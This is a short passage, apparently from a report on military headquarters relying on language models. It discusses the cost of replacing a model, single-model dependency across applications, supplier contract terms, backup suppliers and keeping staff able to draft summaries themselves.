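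Replacing the model means that the developers have to revise the instructions they wrote and the thresholds they set for the old one, and the crew has to learn the new one's mistakes. Several applications may also depend on the same model. If 12 of Transportation Command's 33 applications had used one language model, losing it would have stopped all 12 at once. With a register of applications, the battle NCO could at least check which ones to expect trouble from.

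Contracts can require the supplier to give notice of changes, let the headquarters keep using the old version for a time, and preserve a copy for investigators. A headquarters could also keep a second supplier's model tested and ready, but it would have to run every test on both models. For a small watch floor that uses a language model mainly to draft summaries, it is probably cheaper to have staff who can still write them themselves.
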